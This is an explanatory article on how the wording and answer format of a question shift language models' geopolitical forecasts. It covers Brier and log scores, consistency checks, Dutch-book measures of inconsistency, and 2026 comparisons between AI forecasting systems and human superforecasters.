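# How the way a question is asked changes language models' geopolitical forecasts, and what this means for judging the models

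## How language models give political forecasts and how the forecasts are scored

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any political event, such as a war, an election result or the signing of a treaty. Several start-ups now sell such forecasts, and political scientists have started to compare them with expert opinion. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares probabilities from three AI forecasting companies with those from experts and the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's forecast depends on what it has learned about the world and on the elicitation format, which is everything about how someone asks for the forecast, including the wording, the answers allowed, the instructions and any material that comes with the question.

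A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its forecast changes when the prompt changes but the event does not. In an example with invented numbers, three users ask a model about the chance that at least one Greek or Turkish service member will die in fighting between the two countries before 1 July 2027. The first asks for the probability that this will happen and gets 4%. The second asks for the probability that it will not happen and gets 93%, which implies a 7% chance that it will. The third asks the model to divide 100% among no fighting, fighting without military deaths and fighting with military deaths, and gets 11% for the last. The highest forecast is nearly three times the lowest, although the event is the same. The first two answers also add up to 97% instead of 100%, an error that researchers look for with tests called consistency checks.

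### From an event to a number

The events people want forecast, such as fighting between India and Pakistan, are usually vague. Before a forecast can be scored, somebody has to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event counts as having happened. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives an example from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform. The platform asked whether hostilities between the two countries would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, including at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September 2025. Under those rules, the answer would be No if a hundred soldiers were wounded but none died, or if all the casualties were civilians, however many died. A model that treats the question as "will there be serious fighting?" is therefore forecasting a different event.

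Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces the prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots for yes/no questions, which illustrates the later stages. The prompt first tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview. It then gives the question's title, a paragraph of background, the resolution criteria with their fine print, and a statement that nothing has satisfied these criteria yet. Many paragraphs of summarised news follow as evidence, and then the date. The model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also advises that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". The model must give its answer last, as a percentage from 0 to 100.

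Someone chose every line of that prompt, and different wording might have produced a different forecast. The advice about the status quo presumably lowers the probabilities models give on questions where Yes means change. That may well improve accuracy, since 67% of the yes/no questions in the tournament resolved No, but it also means the forecast slightly reflects Metaculus's own view of how the world works.

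The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. According to Bastani and colleagues, its standard prompts either ask for the forecast directly or have the model reason in writing first. Some questions are generated from data series using a template. One, based on the conflict database ACLED, asked whether the Philippines would see more riots in a coming 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. For these questions, the model gets the current value of the series. Other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and on one of the benchmark's two leaderboards the prompt for these includes the market's current forecast. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, more or less copied that forecast and added almost nothing from its own knowledge of world politics. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's,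 half of them were within half a percentage point of the market's, and 26 of 122 were identical.

Finally, a program has to find the stated probability in the model's text. This is the number the model writes out, as opposed to the probabilities it assigns internally to each possible next word. Extracting the number sometimes goes wrong. Some of Metaculus's bots missed questions because their answers were badly formatted, and Metaculus's *FutureEval* mentions a bot maker who lost roughly $500 in prize money to one bug on a rare question format. Most of the winning bot makers also combine several forecasts, adjust the result with a formula and keep it between a minimum and a maximum, so the published forecast can be a number that no model wrote.

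### Scoring one forecast, and many

The most common score for yes/no questions is the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a model gives a coup a 20% chance, it scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the coup happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

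The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting what it believes. The proof takes one line. If the event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster can do nothing about the first term on the right. The second is smallest, at zero, when f equals p.

That second term also shows how much the way a question is asked can affect a score. If the right probability is 20% and a new wording moves the model's forecast from 20% to 30%, the expected score worsens by 0.1² = 0.01. A 14-point shift would worsen it by about 0.02. In autumn 2025, that was the gap on ForecastBench between GPT-4.5, at 0.101, and the superforecasters, people with a record of top results in forecasting tournaments, at 0.081. (Both figures are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty.)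 An effect of this size can't be detected from a single event, because a 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the coup happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it does not. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes extreme forecasts much more heavily than the Brier score does when they are wrong. If a war breaks out after one model gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. For rare events like wars and coups, the choice between the two rules can change which model scores better.

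Metaculus also compares two forecasters with a log score. If the event happens, a forecaster's head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's. If the bots gave 20% and the humans gave 25%, the bots get 100 × ln(20/25) = −22. If the event does not happen, the score uses the probabilities they gave to No, and the bots get 100 × ln(80/75) = +6.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so it applies to a set of forecasts and not to a single one. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated model gives 20%, about a fifth occur. A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In Metaculus's spring tournament, a third of the yes/no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33% to every one would have been perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would have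 been about 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout.

### The same prompt can return different numbers

A model writes its answer one word piece at a time, normally drawing each piece at random from the likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore lead to different reasoning and a different percentage each time it is run, which is called sampling variation. This is one reason Metaculus has its house bots run their prompt five times on each question and submit an aggregate of the five forecasts. The season report gives scores for the aggregates but not the spread of the five runs, which anyone measuring the effect of a format would need.

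For example, suppose that answers from repeated runs of one prompt have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (again an invented number). Even if the wording makes no difference, the gap between a single run of one wording and a single run of another has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. The 7-point gap between the lowest and highest answers in the Aegean example would then be unremarkable. With 20 runs of each wording, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 5 × √(2/20), or about 1.6 points, and a 7-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

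An experimenter can also run each wording once on many questions. With 100 questions, this estimates the average shift to within about 0.7 points, if the scatter between runs is the only noise. But it doesn't show the effect on any single question, and a wording that raises half the forecasts and lowers the other half will seem to have no effect. Running the same prompt more times doesn't remove any slant in the prompt, because all the runs share it.

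### How models compare with human forecasters in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system and the humans were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, and a p-value of 0.14 is still fairly compatible with a real human lead. Cassi's system and one anonymous entry also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no AI had done before.

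The humans in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024, but newer systems answer newer questions. The institute therefore has to estimate how hard each set of questions was and extrapolate, which it concedes becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result on other grounds, though the firm sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter. It objects that the "market questions", which should require judgement about novel events, included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Neither resembles the new geopolitical situations that clients ask the firm about. Good Judgment also objects that nobody has checked whether the top systems still rely on market prices, as GPT-4.5 did. *The copier line*, an August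 2026 analysis on a forecasting forum, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price available to them, and none demonstrably beat it. Markets are accurate, so a system can fail to beat them and still forecast well, but it is hard to tell how much of a good score on these questions comes from the system's own judgement.

The AI results look stronger on questions from data series, where there is no market price to copy. By July, 17 entries stood above the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary ranking for these questions. But forecasters can do well on them by looking up data and working out base rates (how often similar events have happened before), and the institute itself says language models are unusually well suited to that.

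Metaculus's comparison avoids the 2024 problem because humans and bots answer the same questions in the same season. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 questions that were also given to the bots, which could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and merged their forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes/no questions. It merged the Pros' forecasts in the same way. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

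| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes/no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the eventual outcome a 41% chance and the Pros gave it 50%, and about −1.25 if the bots gave it 49.4% instead. The 95% confidence interval for the spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so a small lead for either side fits the data. That interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, which had about the same number of questions. This suggests that the two teams' forecasts on individual questions are now much closer together.

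*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an even closer result between the Pros and the bots than in spring, with a p-value of 0.935. The change since spring is too small to mean anything. Individual rankings favour the humans more. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did.

The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half. The score also covers more than geopolitics, since the spring questions ranged from elections and geopolitics to sports and cryptocurrencies. The bot team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions, the form that most political forecasts take, and did better on questions about quantities, but these samples are small.

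Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots compete with the site's human users. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. Although he works with one of the companies involved, he likens these results to exhibition matches. Judging by Metaculus's controlled comparison, it is fair to say that the best bots as a team equal top humans, but premature to say that they beat them.

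### Bare models and scaffolds

Most of these results come from scaffolds, which are programs that handle searching, prompting and combining answers for a model. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning before producing a final forecast. ForecastBench ranks such systems on its Tournament leaderboard. Its Baseline leaderboard ranks bare models, which get a standard prompt and no tools. The announcement of parity was not about bare models. Metaculus's house bots fall between bare models and systems like Cassi's, with a news search and one prompt that is run five times.

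Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold adds about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander estimated in November that plain models were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. The simpler bots have had mixed results against human users. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a house bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup when ranked among 1,130 humans, but 33rd of 54 when the ranking included only people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions.

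The best single-prompt bot in Metaculus's bot tournaments has also slipped, from 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this as a sign that models have become better at using scaffolds. That may be right, but the last two ranks are the same as a share of the field. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. Metaculus's own bots kept the same models all season, and the best of them ran GPT-5.1, while outside bot makers could switch to newer models as they came out. Nine of the ten best-placed outside makers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4, so part of their lead over the single-prompt bots may come from the model rather than the scaffold.

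## Rewording, negating and combining the same question

The three users in the Aegean example asked about the same event and got probabilities of 4%, 7% and 11%. At most one of these can be right, and we can tell that without waiting until July 2027. Consistency checks use the same reasoning. A researcher rewrites a question so that the correct forecast must stay the same or change by a known rule, then gives the model both versions and compares the answers. This doesn't require knowing the outcome, so the checks also work on events that are years away.

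### Which rewordings should change the forecast

Write F(P) for the probability a model gives to an event P. Let P be the death of at least one Greek or Turkish service member in fighting between the two countries before 1 July 2027. A paraphrase is a question Q that resolves Yes in exactly the same circumstances, such as "Will fighting between Greece and Turkey kill one or more members of either country's armed forces before 1 July 2027?" The forecast should not move:

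F(P) = F(Q).

This is stricter than the everyday idea of asking the same thing in other words. "Will Greece and Turkey go to war by July 2027?" may sound like the same question, but a pilot could die in a skirmish without a war, so a model that gives the two questions different forecasts may be reading them correctly. Whether two questions are paraphrases depends on their resolution criteria, and a fair test has to reword those as well as the headline.

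For the negation, the question whether nobody will die, the two forecasts should add up to 100%:

F(P) + F(not P) = 1.

A stricter threshold can only lower the forecast. At least ten deaths cannot be more likely than at least one, and the same goes for a shorter time window. In general, if P implies Q, then

F(P) ≤ F(Q).

The rule doesn't say how much lower the forecast should be, which makes it easy to satisfy.

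Joining P to a second event also leaves some room. Suppose Q is now an emergency NATO meeting about the Aegean before the same date. Then

max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)),

max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(F(P) + F(Q), 1).

Conditional questions bring back exact equalities. With F(Q | P) for the forecast of Q given that P happens,

F(P and Q) = F(P) × F(Q | P).

If a model gives the deaths 4% and gives the meeting 75% in case of deaths, it should give the combination 3%. A related rule ties a headline forecast to the scenarios behind it:

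F(P) = F(P | R) × F(R) + F(P | not R) × (1 − F(R)).

Let R be a Greek decision to extend its territorial waters in the Aegean to 12 miles. If a model gives that decision 10%, and gives the deaths 20% with it and 2% without it, the plain forecast for the deaths should be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 3.8%. (These numbers are invented too.)

### From a contradiction to a sure profit

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and its negation 50%. These forecasts can be treated as prices for two contracts, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells one of each takes in $1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, so the trader pays $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when the set breaks the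 rules of probability.

The 10 cents can't serve as a measure of inconsistency, because at fixed prices the trader could repeat the deal forever. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore let the prices move. A trader who moves a price from p₀ to p₁ earns the improvement in the log score, which is ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. The inconsistency V is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

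For a negation pair, write a for F(P) and b for F(not P). The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. The profit on both together is

2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)] if P happens,

2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b] if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. That happens when

p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)],

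and putting this p back into either line gives

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the bracket is √0.30 + √0.20 = 0.9949, and V is about 0.0102. The trader prices the event at 55%, which is the midpoint in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) between 60% and the 50% implied by the other answer.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, so this pair only just fails. They also measure how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from consistency, with a threshold chosen to be about as strict.

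An error of a given size produces a larger V near 0% or 100%. A model that gives a coup 1% and no coup 89% is also 10 points out, but its V is 0.057. The threshold still allows large relative differences between small probabilities. The Aegean answers of 4% for deaths and 93% for no deaths have a V of only 0.004 and pass easily, although the second implies a 7% risk of deaths, nearly twice the first, which would matter to an insurer pricing war risk.

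### How often the models of 2024 failed

In 2024, this study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Labs have long since replaced these models. The base questions were 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 2,621 that GPT-4o wrote from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote the negations, combinations and conditional versions, with resolution criteria. A language model also picked pairs of events worth combining and removed sets whose logic was wrong. Each model answered 500 sets of questions for each rule, except o1-preview, which answered 50 because of its cost. The models answered each question in a separate call.

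These questions were mostly about real events, but not specifically about geopolitics. The instructions for the news questions told GPT-4o to avoid politics. A third set, of 900 invented questions about events up to 2028, included some geopolitical questions, such as whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

The table shows how often forecasts failed each check. Three of the rules are new here. The sum rule is F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q). The "but" rule is F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P). The chain rule extends the conditional rule to three events.

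| Rule | o1-mini, forecasting-site questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o with written reasoning, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Implication (stricter threshold) | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| Sum | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Chain | 30% | 54% | 65% |
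| Headline from scenarios | 47% | 45% | 35% |

The rules for implication and "and" are inequalities, so a wide range of answers satisfies them, whereas any sizeable inconsistency breaks an equality. The low failure rates for these two rules therefore don't show that the models understood those relations better.

Some of the failures must also come from sampling variation. If repeated runs of one prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 16% of paraphrase pairs near 50% will fail by chance. The standard deviation would have to be about 12 points for chance alone to produce o1-mini's 56% failure rate. That seems high, but Paleka and colleagues left measuring how much each model's answers vary between runs to future work, so the share of failures due to wording remains unknown.

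They then tested whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. On the forecasting-site questions, they compared 14 forecasters, counting a model with and without written reasoning as two. The correlation between average inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 when inconsistency was measured by profit and 0.85 when it was measured the other way. On the news questions, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.66. For comparison, the correlation between the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam and their Brier scores was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

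The correlations varied widely between rules. By the profit measure, they were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional rule. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the models with larger negation errors tended to be more accurate. I would not read much into any single figure, because there were so few forecasters and stronger models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations also don't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

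### Negation shifts answers more than paraphrase does

The model o1-mini failed negation and paraphrase checks about equally often, but Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, found a large difference in three small open models. They tested the models, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, on artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes. A model's answers about the two outcomes were two to ten times as inconsistent as its answers to paraphrases. Most of the tests described both outcomes without the word "not" ("the token is red", "the token is blue"), so trouble with negative sentences can't be the whole cause.

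Imel and Qi also tested Qwen3-4B on 48 real claims from fact-checkers. The probabilities it gave a claim and its negation added up to 119% on average. The mean absolute gap from 100% was larger, at 33 points, because some pairs added up to too much and others to too little. These weren't forecasts, though, and the prompts were unusual. They came from a simulation of how opinions spread, so they also included the model's own earlier opinion and those of its neighbours in the simulation.

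A tendency to answer yes would push such sums above 100%, since it raises the answer to both versions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 artificial questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Most models leaned towards Yes or towards No regardless of the logic. Only nine beat chance when scored on the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where Yes is correct and one for questions where No is. Accuracy on the same content differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on how the question expressed negation.

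Imel and Qi found that, on prompts taken from their simulation, Qwen's two answers added up to 118% on average when the source text was missing and 89% when they put it back. The direction of the error depended on the information in the prompt, so a fixed lean towards Yes doesn't fully explain the sums.

Some differences in forecasts between wordings may come from the training text, even if the model learns it perfectly. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a body of text in which half the writers assert a claim, the other half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. If a style identifies its group 60% of the time, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% in one style and 40% in the other. More data won't close the gap, because the model is already predicting correctly what people write in each style.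 In geopolitics, wording often does reveal a side ("special military operation", "invasion"), so the argument is worth taking seriously. But it is a theorem about an idealised model, and later training could reduce the effect.

### Every bet at once

Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions that appear only when many forecasts are put together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the best set of bets against all of a model's answers together. They built their events from real US stock returns between August and December 2025, dividing the next day's return into four ranges. Each range or combination of ranges counted as an event, which gives 14 events after leaving out the impossible one and the certain one. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for the probability of one event per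 session. The study covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and day, with 365,100 answers in total.

The measure is the profit a trader can guarantee per dollar staked:

max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)].

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if outcome j makes event i true and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it exactly. In the 60%/50% example, the trader stakes half a dollar against each event and makes 5 cents. The measure is also the smallest amount x such that changing each forecast by at most x can make them all consistent. In the example, lowering 60% and 50% by 5 points each gives 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%.

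In one case from the study, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, 3.34 points more than their sum. A trader who puts a third of the stake on each of the three events makes about 1.1 cents per dollar.

The most consistent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, lost 0.2 cents per dollar on average. The least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost 20 cents, which means that on an average stock-day any consistent set of probabilities would differ from at least one of its answers by about 20 percentage points or more. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by consistency (a rank correlation of 0.91). Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while differences in Brier score were significant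 for only 32.

Consistency looks very useful for comparing models on this task, which gives the model 60 numbers and asks how often the next one will fall in some range. Careful counting makes the answers both consistent and accurate, so it isn't surprising that the two go together. The agreement may well be weaker for forecasts of a coup in a particular country, because nobody has a table of 60 comparable days to count from.

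GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs of a question 95% of the time, so sampling variation can't explain most of its inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person asking, for instance that they had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts less consistent, in the worst cases by a factor of about ten. Adding a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more consistent, but an instruction to count those returns made them considerably less consistent, as did a real headline about the company.

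The inconsistency also rose when questions linked two stocks or two days, even when the number of events stayed the same and only the logical ties between them increased. Geopolitical scenarios contain many such ties, for example between a border incident, a mobilisation and a call for sanctions.

### Deciding which forecast to change

When two forecasts contradict each other, the rules of probability don't show which one is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. Switching to that pair improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong.

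Dragonevskiy gives a short proof, extending a result from 2009, that repairing forecasts by moving them to the nearest consistent ones lowers their total squared error whatever happens. In the election example, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the candidate misses both margins, from 0.61 to 0.505 if the candidate wins by between 1% and 5%, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the candidate wins by more than 5%. But the proof covers only the total, not the error on each question, and an analyst usually cares about one of the questions more than the others.

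Yuan and colleagues tried to use the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which forecasts to change. They took questions from ForecastBench, which cover real events in areas such as sport, economics, elections and public policy. They gave no separate results for geopolitics. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its negation, a series of stricter and looser versions and, where possible, a full set of alternatives. The resulting clusters averaged about seven questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast each question separately and wrote down its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and reasoning in a cluster and produced a new forecast for each question. The researchers had trained it on earlier ForecastBench questions, giving about equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

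The test used 243 questions from markets and forecasting sites and 1,344 from data series, all released between May and July 2026. Before the repair, the sum of GPT-5.1's forecasts for a question and its negation differed from 100% by about 22 points (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight). The repair cut this to about 7 points, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138.

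In the original forecasts, GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their negations. A consistent forecaster would get the same score on both, because replacing the forecast f with 1 − f and the outcome with its opposite leaves the squared error unchanged. The difference of 0.025 is larger than the difficulty-adjusted gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in autumn 2025. Averaging each forecast with the one implied by its answer to the negated question would have made GPT-5.1 consistent on these pairs, but the published figures imply that its Brier score would have been about 0.152, no better than with the original wording alone.

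The table compares the study's method with several others. "Sum errors" are cases where the forecasts for an event and its negation, or for a set of alternative outcomes, don't add up to 100%. "Order errors" are cases where a stricter event has a higher forecast than a looser one. Changes are relative to GPT-5.1's first forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Sum errors | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
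| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the cluster consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

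Yuan and colleagues stress that no alternative matches their method on both accuracy and consistency, and the table supports this. It also suggests that consistency didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Accuracy improved just as much without any training for consistency, and almost as much when the second model saw no related questions. Removing the written reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. The second model seems to have learned to weigh evidence better than GPT-5.1 did, and its consistency did not reduce its accuracy.

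### Separately, together or in one conversation

Most of these tests put each question in a fresh session, much as different users would. When Andrews and Sarkar instead asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency shrank to about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events without a close logical relation made the forecasts less consistent than asking about them one at a time.

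The improvement seems most likely to come from arithmetic, which a model can do when it sees all the questions, so it isn't much evidence of better judgement. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a whole cluster of questions and told it to reconcile its forecasts, they became perfectly consistent, but its Brier score got worse. Asking questions together is useful for getting a set of scenarios that add up, but measuring how much a forecast depends on its wording requires asking them separately, because a model that sees them together can make its answers match.

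When several questions are asked in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much one answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were paired and covered everyday subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted Yes or No as the model's first answer, regardless of what it would have said, and recorded the change in the log-odds of Yes for the second question. The Yes and No versions of each conversation differed by a single token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the first.

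The first answer shifted the second in all 22 models. Armstrong traced this effect to a pattern in each model's internal activity that was largely the same across topics. Removing the pattern eliminated at least 83% of the effect. But the direction of the shift varied, with a Yes sometimes making the next Yes more likely and sometimes less likely. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt could reverse the direction.

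These models weren't asked for forecasts, and the effect may not carry over from questions about chess to questions about a ceasefire. If it does, an analyst who asks whether a ceasefire will hold and then asks about sanctions could get a different second forecast depending on which answer the model happened to give first. The model's earlier answer adds no information about the world, so that shift would be an error even if it made the two forecasts look more coherent.

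### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A failed check proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong. If a model gives an event 60% and its negation 50%, at least one of the two is 5 points or more from the true probability. This error adds at least 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, averaged over the two questions. That minimum is small, but the actual error may be far larger.

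Passing a check proves much less, because the rules only relate forecasts to each other. A model that gives an invasion 90% and no invasion 10% satisfies the negation rule whether the real chance is 90% or 2%. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the paraphrase, negation and scenario checks. A model that is completely certain of one future is also consistent, and some models are nearly that certain. Dragonevskiy tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the largest seemed almost perfectly consistent on some measures, partly because it was almost completely sure of most of its answers.

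Forcing a model to pass one check can make it worse at others. Paleka and colleagues built a program that replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for a question and its negation with the prices a trader would set, and repeated this up to four times. On the news questions, the share of failed negation checks fell from 43% to 9%, but failures of the "and" rule rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

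## Percentages, odds, words and token probabilities as answers

Consistency checks treat a model's answer as a number, but someone must first choose the format of that answer. Nearly all the forecasts discussed so far were percentages that a model wrote out, and other formats don't always lead to the same forecast. Suppose the evidence a model has seen supports a 2% chance that one country will invade another this year. The table shows invented answers in six formats, with the forecast a program would record from each.

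| Format | Request | Possible answer | Recorded forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | A number from 0 to 100 | 2% | 2% |
| Odds | The X in "1 chance in X" | 50 | 1/50 = 2% |
| Fixed grid | A whole number from 0 to 7 | 0 | 0/7 = 0% |
| Word | A term from the US intelligence agencies' official list | "Remote" | 3%, the middle of the official range of 1–5% |
| Several estimates | Five percentages with weights | 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 10%, equally weighted | 3.6% |
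| Token probabilities | Yes or No | 0.03 on "Yes" and 0.72 on "No" | 0.03/0.75 = 4% |

### Percentages and the cost of rounding

A percentage needs the least interpretation, since a program only has to find the number in the text. But an answer of "0.5" may mean half a percent or an even chance, and a model may read the scale backwards. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, noticed in early trials that models sometimes gave higher numbers to less likely events, so they stated the direction of the scale in their prompts.

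People forecasting world events mostly use round numbers, and a model that learned from their writing may do the same. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) studied 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, part of a tournament funded by US intelligence. The 380 questions were geopolitical, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%.

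To test how coarser answers would affect accuracy, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into ranges, moved each forecast to the middle of its range and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal ranges, the official US intelligence scale since 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
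| Three ranges, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two ranges, like "we judge that it will" and "that it won't" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

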